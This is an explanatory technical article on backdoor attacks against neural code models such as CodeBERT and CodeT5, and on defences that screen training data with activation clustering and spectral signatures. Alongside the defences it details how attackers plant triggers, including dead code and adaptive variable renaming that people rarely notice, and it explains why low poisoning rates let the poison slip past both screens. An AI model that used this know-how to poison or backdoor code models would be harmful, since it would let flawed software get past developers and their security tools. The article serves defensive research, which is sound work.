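# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in Neural Code Models, and Why Pre-training Backdoors Can Escape

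## How code models are backdoored and where a defender can intervene

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to classify, search, summarise, translate or write programs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output chosen in advance by an attacker (the target) when the code contains a particular pattern (the trigger). On other code, the model works as its users expect. Anyone can add code to the public repositories that supply much of the training data, and many developers build on models published by strangers, so attackers have several ways to plant a backdoor. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) notes that companies increasingly deploy large generative code models in commercial tools. A planted behaviour can therefore end up in working software.

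Researchers have published more on backdoor attacks against code models than on defences. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to August 2024 and found 16 papers on attacks and four on defences.

### Two stages of training

Most current code models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the network on a large, general collection of code using a task that needs no human labels, such as guessing hidden tokens (the words and symbols of a program). In fine-tuning, the same developer or somebody else trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one job. CodeSearchNet, a common pre-training corpus, holds about 6 million functions in six programming languages, while Devign, a common data set for fine-tuning models to find security flaws, has 21,000 training functions.

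After the first stage, the developer can upload the saved model weights, called a checkpoint, to a public site such as Hugging Face for others to fine-tune. Studies throughout this research use two checkpoints, CodeBERT and CodeT5. CodeBERT is an encoder, which turns a program into a representation, a vector of internal activations. CodeT5 adds a decoder, which writes an output sequence from the encoder's output.

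Researchers divide the tasks that code models perform into understanding tasks and generation tasks. An understanding task produces a label or a ranking. Defect detection determines whether a function is vulnerable, clone detection whether two programs do the same thing, and code search which snippet best fits a query. A generation task produces a sequence of text or code, such as a summary, a translation into another programming language, a repair, or the completion of a half-written line. The division matters for backdoors because an attacker's target output on an understanding task is usually a single label, whereas on a generation task it may be one altered statement in an otherwise correct function.

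### A backdoor as a pair of functions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as two functions. The trigger function $t$ turns a program $x$ into a slightly different program $t(x)$. The target function $r$ turns the correct output $y$ into the output that the attacker wants, $r(y)$. If $F$ is the trained model, the backdoor succeeds to the degree that

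$$P\big[F(t(x)) = r(y)\big]$$

is high, where the probability runs over programs of the kind the model normally receives.

Take a defect detector that labels each function "defective" or "safe". The attacker lets $t$ insert a statement that never runs, and lets $r$ map either label to "safe". Suppose that 1,050 of the 21,000 training functions, a poisoning rate of 5%, carry that statement together with the label "safe", whatever flaws they contain. These are the poisoned examples. Training then minimises a sum with two parts,

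$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(F(x), y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(F(t(x)), r(y)\big),$$

where the loss $L$ is the penalty for a wrong output. The clean part keeps the detector accurate on ordinary functions, which is why a routine accuracy test turns up nothing unusual. The poisoned part rewards a shortcut: if the statement is there, answer "safe". Once the detector is in use, the attacker writes a function with a security hole, adds the statement, and the detector passes it.

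The detector has a static target, which is the same output for every triggered input. A dynamic target depends on the correct output. For instance, a poisoned summariser might begin an otherwise accurate description by falsely saying that the method is thread-safe. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi installed both kinds in models that predict a method's name from its body. With static targets, a 1% poisoning rate was enough for success rates between 93.6% and 99.9%. Dynamic targets were much harder to install. Even at 10% poisoning, their success rates stayed below 70% on Java and below 20% on Python. The models' scores on clean code barely changed in either case. Those models were small by later standards, but in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) also reached almost perfect success with static targets at 5% poisoning on the pre-trained models CodeBERT,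 CodeT5 and PLBART.

### Triggers that leave the program intact

An attacker who targets a model of English can use a rare word as the trigger. In code, a stray word may stop the program from compiling or change what it does, so *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) requires code triggers to preserve the program's meaning. For example, an attacker trying to get a working flaw past the defect detector has no use for a function that no longer compiles.

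Dead code, meaning code that never executes, meets the requirement. It is usually a branch whose condition is always false. Optimising compilers delete code that they can prove unreachable, but the proof can fail when the condition calls a mathematical function whose well-known range the compiler does not model. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi reported in 2020 that Clang, an industrial compiler, could not establish at its highest optimisation level that a sine is never below −2, and that JBMC, a verification tool for Java, failed on the same example. Newer versions may well handle that case, but an attacker can write conditions that are harder to refute.

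Triggers differ in how much they vary from one poisoned example to the next:

- A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code every time.
- A grammatical trigger is dead code that the attacker draws at random from a small grammar, so that the condition, the numbers and the message change between examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had expected this variety to weaken the backdoor and found it almost as effective as a fixed trigger.
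- An adaptive trigger fits each program separately. Yang and colleagues rename a function's own variables, and choose the new names with the help of a small model of their own so that they push the prediction towards the target.

Adaptive triggers are much harder for people to notice. When Yang and colleagues asked three participants to identify poisoned examples, they found all of those with fixed triggers, 88.89% of those with grammatical triggers and 4.45% of those with adaptive triggers. Three people is a small sample, but the gap is very wide. However, a defender can erase a trigger that relies on renaming by replacing all variable names with standard ones, which led Li and colleagues to prefer dead code.

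### Three attackers

A defender's options depend on the attacker's level of access. The least privileged attacker only contributes data that somebody later uses for fine-tuning. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists the channels: publishing repositories, sending pull requests to popular projects, posting snippets on developer forums, and inflating stars and forks so that data collectors pick up the poisoned code. This attacker does not control the training and may not even know which model the victim will use. The defender is in a fairly strong position, because they have every training example, have full control of the training run, and can inspect the resulting model's representations.

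A contributor can also poison a pre-training corpus through the same channels, but the attack differs in two ways. First, the attacker may need far more poisoned samples. A poisoning rate of 1% means 210 functions in Devign's training set and about 60,000 in a corpus the size of CodeSearchNet, though the two may not require the same rate. Second, a general corpus has no labels such as "safe" and "defective" for the attacker to falsify. Completion models seem easier to backdoor this way because their task is close to the pre-training task. The organisation that does the pre-training can screen the corpus, but developers who download the model usually cannot.

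The most powerful attacker trains and publishes the checkpoint. In Li and colleagues' scenario, this attacker controls the pre-training data and the training objective, and so can tie triggers directly to internal representations or to particular edits of the output. The attacker has no control after the download, when victims fine-tune the model on their own clean data, but one checkpoint can still carry the backdoor into many users' models and many different tasks. The victim can examine only the weights, the model's behaviour, and the fine-tuning data, which contains no trace of the backdoor.

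Chen and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker controls only the data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training. Of the 16 attack papers they cover, 13 study data poisoning and four study model poisoning, with one paper studying both. Evidence about attackers who train and publish a model should not be applied to attackers who only plant files in a corpus. For example, Li and colleagues poisoned CodeSearchNet and also rewrote the training objective, so their success rates do not measure how well planted files alone would work in pre-training.

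### Five points of intervention

Defence papers mostly assume a defender who knows that backdoors exist but not which trigger to look for. *CodePurify* (2024), a typical example, assumes the defender can query the model and has a correctly labelled validation set, but has no information about the poisoned data or how the model was trained. The validation set confirms that the model works on clean code, but it can't expose the backdoor because none of its functions contains the trigger.

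A defender can intervene earliest in the training data. A data screen tries to find and remove poisoned examples by examining either the code text or the representations of a model trained on the suspect set. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine the representations, and the developer then retrains on the remaining data. Chen and colleagues call such methods "pre-training defences", meaning defences applied before any training rather than defences for the pre-training stage. The developer can next intervene during training, by altering the loss so that the model fits the trigger less closely. Both approaches need an honest party who holds the data and runs the training. For the defect detector, such a party exists if the poison came in with the fine-tuning set, but not if the attacker planted it while pre-training the checkpoint.

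Later, a defender can test the finished model for a backdoor, or prune or reset some of its weights. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can do this before or after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also place a filter in front of the deployed model to block suspicious inputs. Li and colleagues advise developers to check a model's outputs before using them. For the defect detector, this would mean sending some of the functions it labels safe to a second tool or a human reviewer. They also want model-sharing sites to publish digital signatures with the weights. A signature lets a user verify who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

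### Measuring a defence

Suppose that a training set has 10,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, and that a screen removes the 750 most suspicious. Removing one and a half times the expected number of poisoned examples is a common setting. An invented but plausible result would be:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Kept | 50 | 9,200 | 9,250 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

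Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the screen flags, which here is 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake, here 300 of 9,500, or 3.2%. The screen keeps 9,250 examples, of which 9,200 (99.5%) are clean. That last percentage makes any screen look good, because 95% of the set was clean to begin with.

Yang and colleagues define "detection success rate" as the number of poisoned examples found divided by the number of examples removed. In the table, that would be 450 out of 750, and even a perfect screen could reach only 500 out of 750, about 67%. Yet at this same setting they report rates above 99% for fixed and grammatical triggers, so these rates make sense only as recall.

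Two measures matter most for the model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right, and a defence that ruins it is of little use. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the target output. This rate can mislead for the defect detector. If half of the test functions are safe, a perfect detector with no backdoor calls that half "safe" and scores 50%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a success only when a clean model would not have given the target. The simplest remedy is to test only on defective functions.

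For generation tasks, Li and colleagues measure attack success at two levels. Statement-level success requires only that the attacker's edit appears, while function-level success also requires the rest of the function to be correct. When translating Java into C#, their backdoored CodeT5 inserted the attacker's statement in 96.2% of attempts but produced an otherwise correct function in only 55.2%. In code search, the usual measure is the average rank of the triggered snippet as a fraction of the result list, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

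The attack success rate under defence is the rate after the defender has applied the defence and, for a data screen, retrained the model. Recall is a poor substitute. The 50 poisoned examples that survive in the table are 0.54% of the remaining data, and a backdoor may not need many more. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments, with a grammatical trigger and a static target at 5% poisoning, the screen caught 96.0% of the poisoned examples, but the retrained model still produced the target for 31.6% of triggered inputs.

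## Screening training data by activation clustering

Activation clustering splits the representations of training examples into two groups and flags a group that is unusually small. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image and text classifiers. IBM distributes an implementation in an open-source library, which *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents. The method's main advantage is that the defender needs only the suspect training set and a model trained on it, without any data known to be clean.

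### One label, two reasons

Suppose that the backdoored defect detector labels two functions "safe". One has no flaw, and the detector labels it "safe" because it finds features that it has learned to associate with safe code. The other has a buffer overflow and the attacker's dead code, which is the trigger. The detector finds features of defective code in this function, but the trigger causes the "safe" label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues argue that this difference should appear in the activations, separating the poisoned examples from the rest of the "safe" class.

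Different kinds of ordinary example within a class could also lie apart from one another. Their hypothesis is that this matters less, because training rewards a classifier for separating classes, not for separating the varieties within a class. That seems reasonable for a small network trained from scratch on one task. It is less obviously true of CodeBERT, which learned a great deal about how programs differ before it was fine-tuned on two labels. A finding from speech models that perform several tasks at once gives reason for caution. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) found that the representations grouped first by what the model had learned to recognise, such as the speaker's gender, and that the backdoor was only a secondary feature.

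### The procedure

1. Train a model on the whole suspect set. The model has to learn the backdoor, since otherwise its activations contain nothing to find.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, as a single vector. On handwritten digits, this layer alone gave better detection than several layers together.
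3. Separate the vectors by label. The published algorithm uses the label that the model predicts, which will rarely differ from the label in the data if the model fits its training set well.
4. Reduce the dimensions of each group, because distances in a space of thousands of dimensions distinguish poorly between near and far points. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues kept ten numbers per example, using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Six or fourteen worked about as well.
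5. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and if so remove it and retrain.

The k-means step has a bias that matters here. The algorithm looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their own cluster's centre. That is the same as looking for the split that maximises

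$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the cluster sizes and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their centres. The fraction favours even splits. For 1,000 examples it is 47.5 if the clusters hold 950 and 50, but 249.6 if they hold 520 and 480. A group of 50 poisoned examples therefore beats a roughly even split only if its centre lies about 2.3 times as far from the rest as the two halves lie from each other. For a group of ten, the factor is about five. So a lower poisoning rate makes the poison harder to isolate even when the trigger changes each representation by just as much.

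### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poisoned examples, so the defender needs a rule for interpreting them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three such rules.

The test that needs the least computation is relative size. The defender sets an upper limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned and flags any cluster whose share is below it. This assumes that the poisoned examples form their own cluster and that a clean class splits into clusters of roughly equal size. The limit must be a share of the class, not of the whole data set. If 5% of a defect-detection data set is poisoned, all of it labelled "safe", and the clean functions are split equally between the two labels, then about 9.5% of the "safe" class is poisoned and a 5% limit would miss it.

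The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is near 1 for two compact, distant clusters and near 0 for an arbitrary cut through a single cloud. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. This rule assumes that only poison produces two distinct clusters, and that less than half of the class is poisoned.

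Exclusionary reclassification is the rule that takes the most computation. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. If $l$ examples receive their original label and $p$ receive the most common other label, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned when $l/p$ is below 1. The new model has never learned the trigger, so it should label poisoned examples by their real content and give most clean examples their original label.

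Reclassification depends on the poisoned examples being mislabelled. In the 2018 threat model they always are, because the attacker takes examples from one class and relabels them as another. An attacker could instead insert the dead code into functions of both kinds and label them all "safe". If half of those functions really are safe, even a perfect new model gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the threshold. The new model also needs to be accurate, because the ratios for clean and poisoned clusters get closer together as it makes more errors.

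### The original experiments

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit up. In LISA, a set of traffic signs, they put a picture of a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. In a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

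With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of examples on the correct side. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, worse than the 90% or so that a defender would get by calling everything clean. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of the stop signs used for poison, or on reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned. The clusters were also easy to interpret. The main words in the small cluster of reviews included the attacker's signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

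Further experiments tested whether the method would confuse ordinary variety within a class with poison. One merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Another poisoned the varied class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed limits. The method's accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher.

Reclassification was by far the best decision rule. No poisoned class had a ratio above 0.13, and no clean class had one below 3.54. Relative size also worked, although some clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, so the suggested threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 would miss the poisoned version, even though the threshold was based on these data.

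The researchers repaired the model by giving the detected examples their true labels and continuing training, which took 14 passes over those examples instead of 80 over the full set. On digits with 33% poison, this cut the error on each class from 31–35% to 1.6% or less.

These tests used small networks, conspicuous triggers and heavily poisoned classes. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, leaves clean and poisoned representations poorly separated.

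The silhouette threshold has not carried over to other networks either. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), all ten classes of one poisoned image set scored between 0.307 and 0.343, so a threshold of 0.15 would have flagged them all. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), the threshold that caught the most attacks on CIFAR-10 without a false alarm was 0.52 for a wide network and 0.29 for a narrower version of the same design. A real defender could not tune the threshold this way without knowing which data sets were poisoned.

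The choice of network affected the clusters as well as the threshold. Xiang and colleagues gave the screen the class the attacker had targeted and set it to delete the smaller cluster. In a test with one barely visible trigger and 500 poisoned images, the screen removed 88.4% of the poisoned images and no clean images when it used the wide network. When it used the narrower network, it removed 30.6% of the poisoned images and 45.0% of the clean images in the class.

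### A class of 1,000 functions

Suppose that the detector's "safe" class has 1,000 functions, 50 of which are defective functions with the trigger and a false label. The defender hopes for clusters of 950 and 50. Now suppose that about half of the class comes from a video library and half from a machine emulator. The two projects use different types, helper functions and naming habits, and k-means may well return clusters of 520 and 480 that follow this difference. If the attacker chose functions without regard to the project, about 48% of the poison, or 24 functions, falls into the smaller cluster. Deleting that cluster has these effects:

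| Split | Poisoned functions deleted | Clean functions deleted | Poisoned functions kept | Clean functions kept | Poisoned share afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 950 / 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 0% |
| 520 / 480 | 24 | 456 | 26 | 494 | 5% |

With the even split, deleting the smaller cluster removes almost half of the clean functions and leaves the poisoned share unchanged. If that cluster is the emulator's code, most of the emulator functions left in the training set are labelled "defective", and the retrained detector could learn to associate the emulator's style with defects.

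The decision rules can prevent the deletion without finding the poison. Neither cluster is small enough to fall below a 10% limit. The smaller cluster would also pass reclassification, because a perfect new model would give 456 functions their old label and at most 24 the other, a ratio of at least 19. Under either rule, all 50 poisoned functions stay in the training set. The silhouette rule could give either result, because two very different projects can form two compact clusters without an attack.

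Such roughly even splits occur with code. In 15 of the 18 settings that Yang and colleagues tried, the smaller cluster held between 34% and 49% of all examples, though at most 5% of the data was poisoned.

### Choices that code forces

The 2018 classifiers had an obvious layer from which to take activations, and it produced one fixed-size vector for each input. A model such as CodeBERT produces a vector for every token, so the defender has to reduce these to one vector per input.

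Yang and colleagues joined the vectors end to end. Each function has 256 token positions with 748 numbers at each, for a total of 191,488 numbers, which they then reduced to three. The drawback is that each number is tied to a fixed position. A trigger near the top of one function affects different numbers from a trigger near the bottom of another, and a difference in length alone changes a large part of the vector.

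Averaging the token vectors removes the dependence on position but dilutes the trigger. Ten tokens of dead code in a 200-token function contribute only 5% of the average, although this type of model also mixes information between tokens, so part of the trigger's effect may appear in the other 95%. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi encountered dilution with code2seq, which encodes many paths through a program's syntax tree and averages them. Spectral signatures worked poorly on the average and much better on the context vectors, the weighted combinations of path encodings that the decoder computes for each word it writes. In a simpler model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, the encoder's final state was enough. Word counts and the embeddings of individual tokens did not work at all.

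For a classifier built on CodeBERT, the closest equivalent of the layer used in the original 2018 method is usually the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which the classifier uses to compute the label. For a completion model, it is the last hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) used this state and reduced it to ten independent components, as in the original method.

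Studies also differ in how they reduce the dimensions, which makes their results hard to compare. Yang and colleagues kept three principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and described this as the original setting, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used three only for their plots and ten independent components for their experiments. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, also tried t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together but distorts the larger distances that k-means relies on. None of the variants in that study isolated the poisoned examples, though these contained no trigger.

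The hardest choice is how to group the examples. A defect detector has two labels, but a summariser may produce a different sentence for every function, so there are no classes to group by. The simplest response is to cluster the whole training set at once, as Yang and colleagues did for summaries and method names. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) did the same for search, and the screen found less than 35% of the poison. Clustering the whole set makes the method much weaker. Suppose there are 10,000 examples in ten equal classes, and an attacker moves 100 of them into one class. They make up about 9% of that class, and k-means will separate them, rather than split the class evenly, if their distance from the other examples is at least about 1.7 times the distance between the halves of an even split. In the whole set they make up 1%, and the required ratio rises to about five. The ordinary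 differences between examples are also larger, because the whole set contains every kind of program.

A defender can instead group examples by the text of their outputs. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) does this for examples that an earlier step marked as suspicious. It represents each response by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and allows up to ten clusters. It treats the loosest cluster as clean and the others as poison, because responses that contain the same malicious text resemble one another. This suits static targets, but dynamic targets are likely to be harder to detect because most of the output still varies from example to example.

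For code completion, the defender could group examples that make the same choice in the output, such as lines that select a particular encryption mode, but would have to guess which choice the attacker is targeting. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their defender files from the attacker's poisoning set, but the screen still flagged at least a third of the clean files in every test.

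## Screening training data by spectral signatures

In the spectral signature method, the defender finds the direction in which the model's representations of the training examples vary most, scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, and removes the highest scorers. Unlike activation clustering, the method doesn't depend on k-means separating the clean examples from the poisoned ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed it for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code.

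As the backdoored defect detector learns to associate the trigger with "safe", training strengthens the parts of its representation that respond to the trigger. This shifts the representations of the poisoned functions in the same direction, away from those of the clean functions that share their label. The shift increases the variance along that direction, so the defender can find the direction without knowing what the trigger looks like.

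### The procedure

1. Train a model on the whole suspect set and take a representation $R(x)$ of every example from one of its later layers.
2. For each label, compute the average representation $\hat R$ and subtract it from the representation of each example with that label. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$. This is the unit vector along which the centred representations vary most, also known as the first principal component.
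4. Give each example the score
$$s(x) = \big((R(x)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$
The square is there because the poison may lie on either side of the average.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.
6. Retrain from fresh random weights, since the old model already contains the backdoor.

The defender has to guess the poisoning rate ε in advance. In the class of 1,000 "safe" functions with 50 poisoned, a correct guess of 5% deletes 75 functions, so 25 clean ones are lost even if the ranking is perfect. A guess of 1% deletes only 15 and leaves at least 35 poisoned functions in place. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real defender is unlikely to know the rate. The published algorithm also removes the same quota from every label, including labels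 that the attacker never touched.

### When the scores separate clean from poisoned

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations for one label, $W$ the distribution of poisoned ones, and $F=(1-\varepsilon)D+\varepsilon W$ the mixture that the defender sees. Let $\mu_F$ be the mean of the mixture and $v$ its direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues call $D$ and $W$ ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off $t>0$ with

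$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F,v\rangle|>t\,\big]<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F,v\rangle|<t\,\big]<\varepsilon.$$

Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the cut-off, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

Meeting the definition does not guarantee that removing the top share ε will remove all the poison, although Tran and colleagues write that it essentially does. In the class of 1,000, the definition allows 47 of the 950 clean functions to lie beyond the cut-off along with 48 of the 50 poisoned ones. If those 47 clean functions had the highest scores, the 75 deletions would remove only 28 poisoned functions. In practice, the groups are often much further apart than the definition requires.

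Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which separability holds. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the means of the two groups. The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of a group can lie further than $t$ from its own mean in a given direction. Setting that share to ε gives $t=\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a cut-off to fit between the groups, their means must be roughly twice that far apart along $v$. It remains to show that $v$ points nearly the right way, and the condition ensures that at least two thirds of the squared distance between the means lies along it. Two thirds of $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is $(2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$, which is about what the cut-off needs.

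The condition requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about 24.5 at 1%. The screen can succeed with smaller separations, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for much less favorable data than a defender will usually have.

### Why a shift produces variance

Consider a single direction, along which the clean functions have mean 0. The trigger moves the poisoned functions by δ and leaves their spread unchanged. The mean of the mixture is then εδ. The centre of the clean group lies εδ from this mean and the centre of the poisoned group $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$, which adds

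$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\delta)^2+\varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\delta\big)^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$$

to the variance. In many dimensions, with $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$ and $\Sigma$ for a covariance matrix, the same calculation gives

$$\Sigma_F=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is the spectral signature. K-means chooses the split that maximises the same quantity, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$, multiplied by the number of examples, so both screens lose power as the poisoning rate falls. The factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%, and it can be far smaller in a pre-training corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model backdoored with 250 documents,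 which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. At that share, a trigger would have to shift representations by about 790 standard deviations to double the variance along the direction of the shift.

Whether the defender finds the signature depends on how much the clean data varies in other directions. Suppose a representation has only two dimensions, a trigger axis and a style axis that reflects ordinary differences in how people write code. Clean functions have a variance of 1 along the trigger axis and 4 along the style axis. The trigger shifts poisoned functions by 10 along the trigger axis only.

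| Poisoning rate | Variance, trigger axis | Variance, style axis | Top direction |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 1 + 4.75 = 5.75 | 4 | Trigger axis |
| 1% | 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 | 4 | Style axis |

At 5%, the top singular vector lies along the trigger axis. Poisoned functions have an average score of about 91 and clean functions of 1.25, so the screen finds the poison easily. (The sufficient condition would have required a shift of about 22 here.)

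At a poisoning rate of 1%, the top vector lies along the style axis, where poisoned and clean functions look alike. Removing the functions with the top 1.5% of scores catches about 1.5% of the poison, no better than deleting functions at random. The poisoned functions are still ten standard deviations of the clean data away from the others, but in a different direction from the one the screen measures. The top vector switches between these directions at a poisoning rate of about 3.1%, so a modest drop in the amount of poison can make a near-perfect screen useless.

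Scoring each function by the sum of its squared projections on both singular vectors solves the problem. At a 1% poisoning rate, poisoned functions then score about 103 on average and clean functions about 5. This separation is the reason to use several singular vectors instead of one.

Two vectors are enough here only because the example has two dimensions. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, clean functions may have a variance above 1.99 in dozens of directions, and the trigger direction could rank thirtieth. Adding vectors also makes the score noisier. Suppose the score covers the trigger axis and 100 style axes, each normally distributed with a variance of 4. Clean functions would score about 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 57, so the extra 98 points from the trigger would often be hard to distinguish from normal variation among clean functions.

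### Results on images

Tran and colleagues tested the one-vector score on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images from one class, added a coloured pixel or a small X or L shape, and put 250 or 500 of them into another class under a false label. They report 36 runs on a residual network, a standard design for image recognition. In 33 runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after screening.

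In the run with the most survivors, 57 of the 250 poisoned images, which were planes labelled as birds, remained after screening. The retrained model classified planes with the trigger as birds 2.0% of the time, against 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images, so 57 images were too few to reinstall the backdoor. In all three runs where more than ten poisoned images survived, the backdoor had worked less than 90% of the time before screening. This fits the theory, since a trigger that the model has learned less well should shift the representations less.

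The signature is visible in the singular values. For clean images of birds, the two largest were 1,194 and 1,116. Adding the poisoned planes raised them to 1,613 and 1,207. For cats, poisoning raised them from 1,017 and 892 to 1,884 and 1,031. In both classes, the second value after poisoning is close to the first value before poisoning, as expected if the poison created a new top direction and pushed the old one into second place.

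Detection required the learned representation, since the signal was too weak in raw pixels. The lengths of the representation vectors only partly separated poisoned examples from clean ones, because a vector's length combines too many directions.

### Variety within a class

A class may contain natural groups that differ from one another as much as poisoned data differs from clean data. Two reviewers raised this concern in the reports that NeurIPS (2018) published with the spectral signatures paper. They also wanted to see what an attacker who knew about the screen could do.

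Tran and colleagues ran one test on a varied class, merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets and adding images of cars with a trigger. The screen removed every poisoned car image in all eight runs. One reviewer was still unconvinced after the rebuttal because nobody had tested the method on harmless outliers or on classes with sharply distinct groups.

The variance formula suggests when such groups would matter for code. In the earlier example, half of the "safe" class comes from a video library and half from a machine emulator. If the two projects are a distance $d$ apart, they add $0.25d^2$ to the variance, while 5% poison with a shift of $\delta$ adds $0.0475\delta^2$. The poison therefore produces the top direction only if $\delta$ is at least 2.3 times $d$, the same factor as for k-means.

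Failure does less damage here, though, because the spectral screen never deletes more than its quota, while k-means could lead the defender to delete a whole project. Using a second singular vector may also prevent the failure. Both projects lie equally far from the overall mean, so the project direction adds a similar amount to every score, and the poisoned examples still score highest.

Code from a small project is more likely to be mistaken for poisoned code than code from a large one. If 5% of the class came from an unusual but clean library, its functions would form a small group far from the mean, just as poisoned functions do, so the score couldn't be used to separate the two.

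### Rescaling the clean variation

The failure in the two-dimensional example also occurs in real networks. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, using a one-pixel trigger. With 512 or more poisoned images, the one-vector screen removed the backdoor completely. With about 64 to 256, it failed, and 125 were enough to give the attacker a 63% success rate. In this range the screen deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones, which made the retrained model more vulnerable than one trained with no defence.

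Plots of the representations confirmed the cause by showing that the poisoned images were indistinguishable from clean ones along the top directions but separate in directions where the data varied less. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with 250 images, so whether the method works must depend on the network, the layer and the trigger, not only on the number of poisoned examples.

Hayase and colleagues first rescale the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the two-dimensional example, this means dividing the style axis by two. Both clean variances become 1, and at 1% poisoning the trigger axis again has the largest variance, 1.99. The defender does not know which examples are clean, and the poison distorts the ordinary estimate of the covariance, so they use a robust estimator, which a small share of bad data can move only slightly.

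This estimator needs many more examples than dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 images, so the method had to reduce the dimensions first, and keeping as many as 60 could still make it fail. When the estimator worked, whitening greatly improved the screen, which then removed the one-pixel backdoor at every poisoning level tested.

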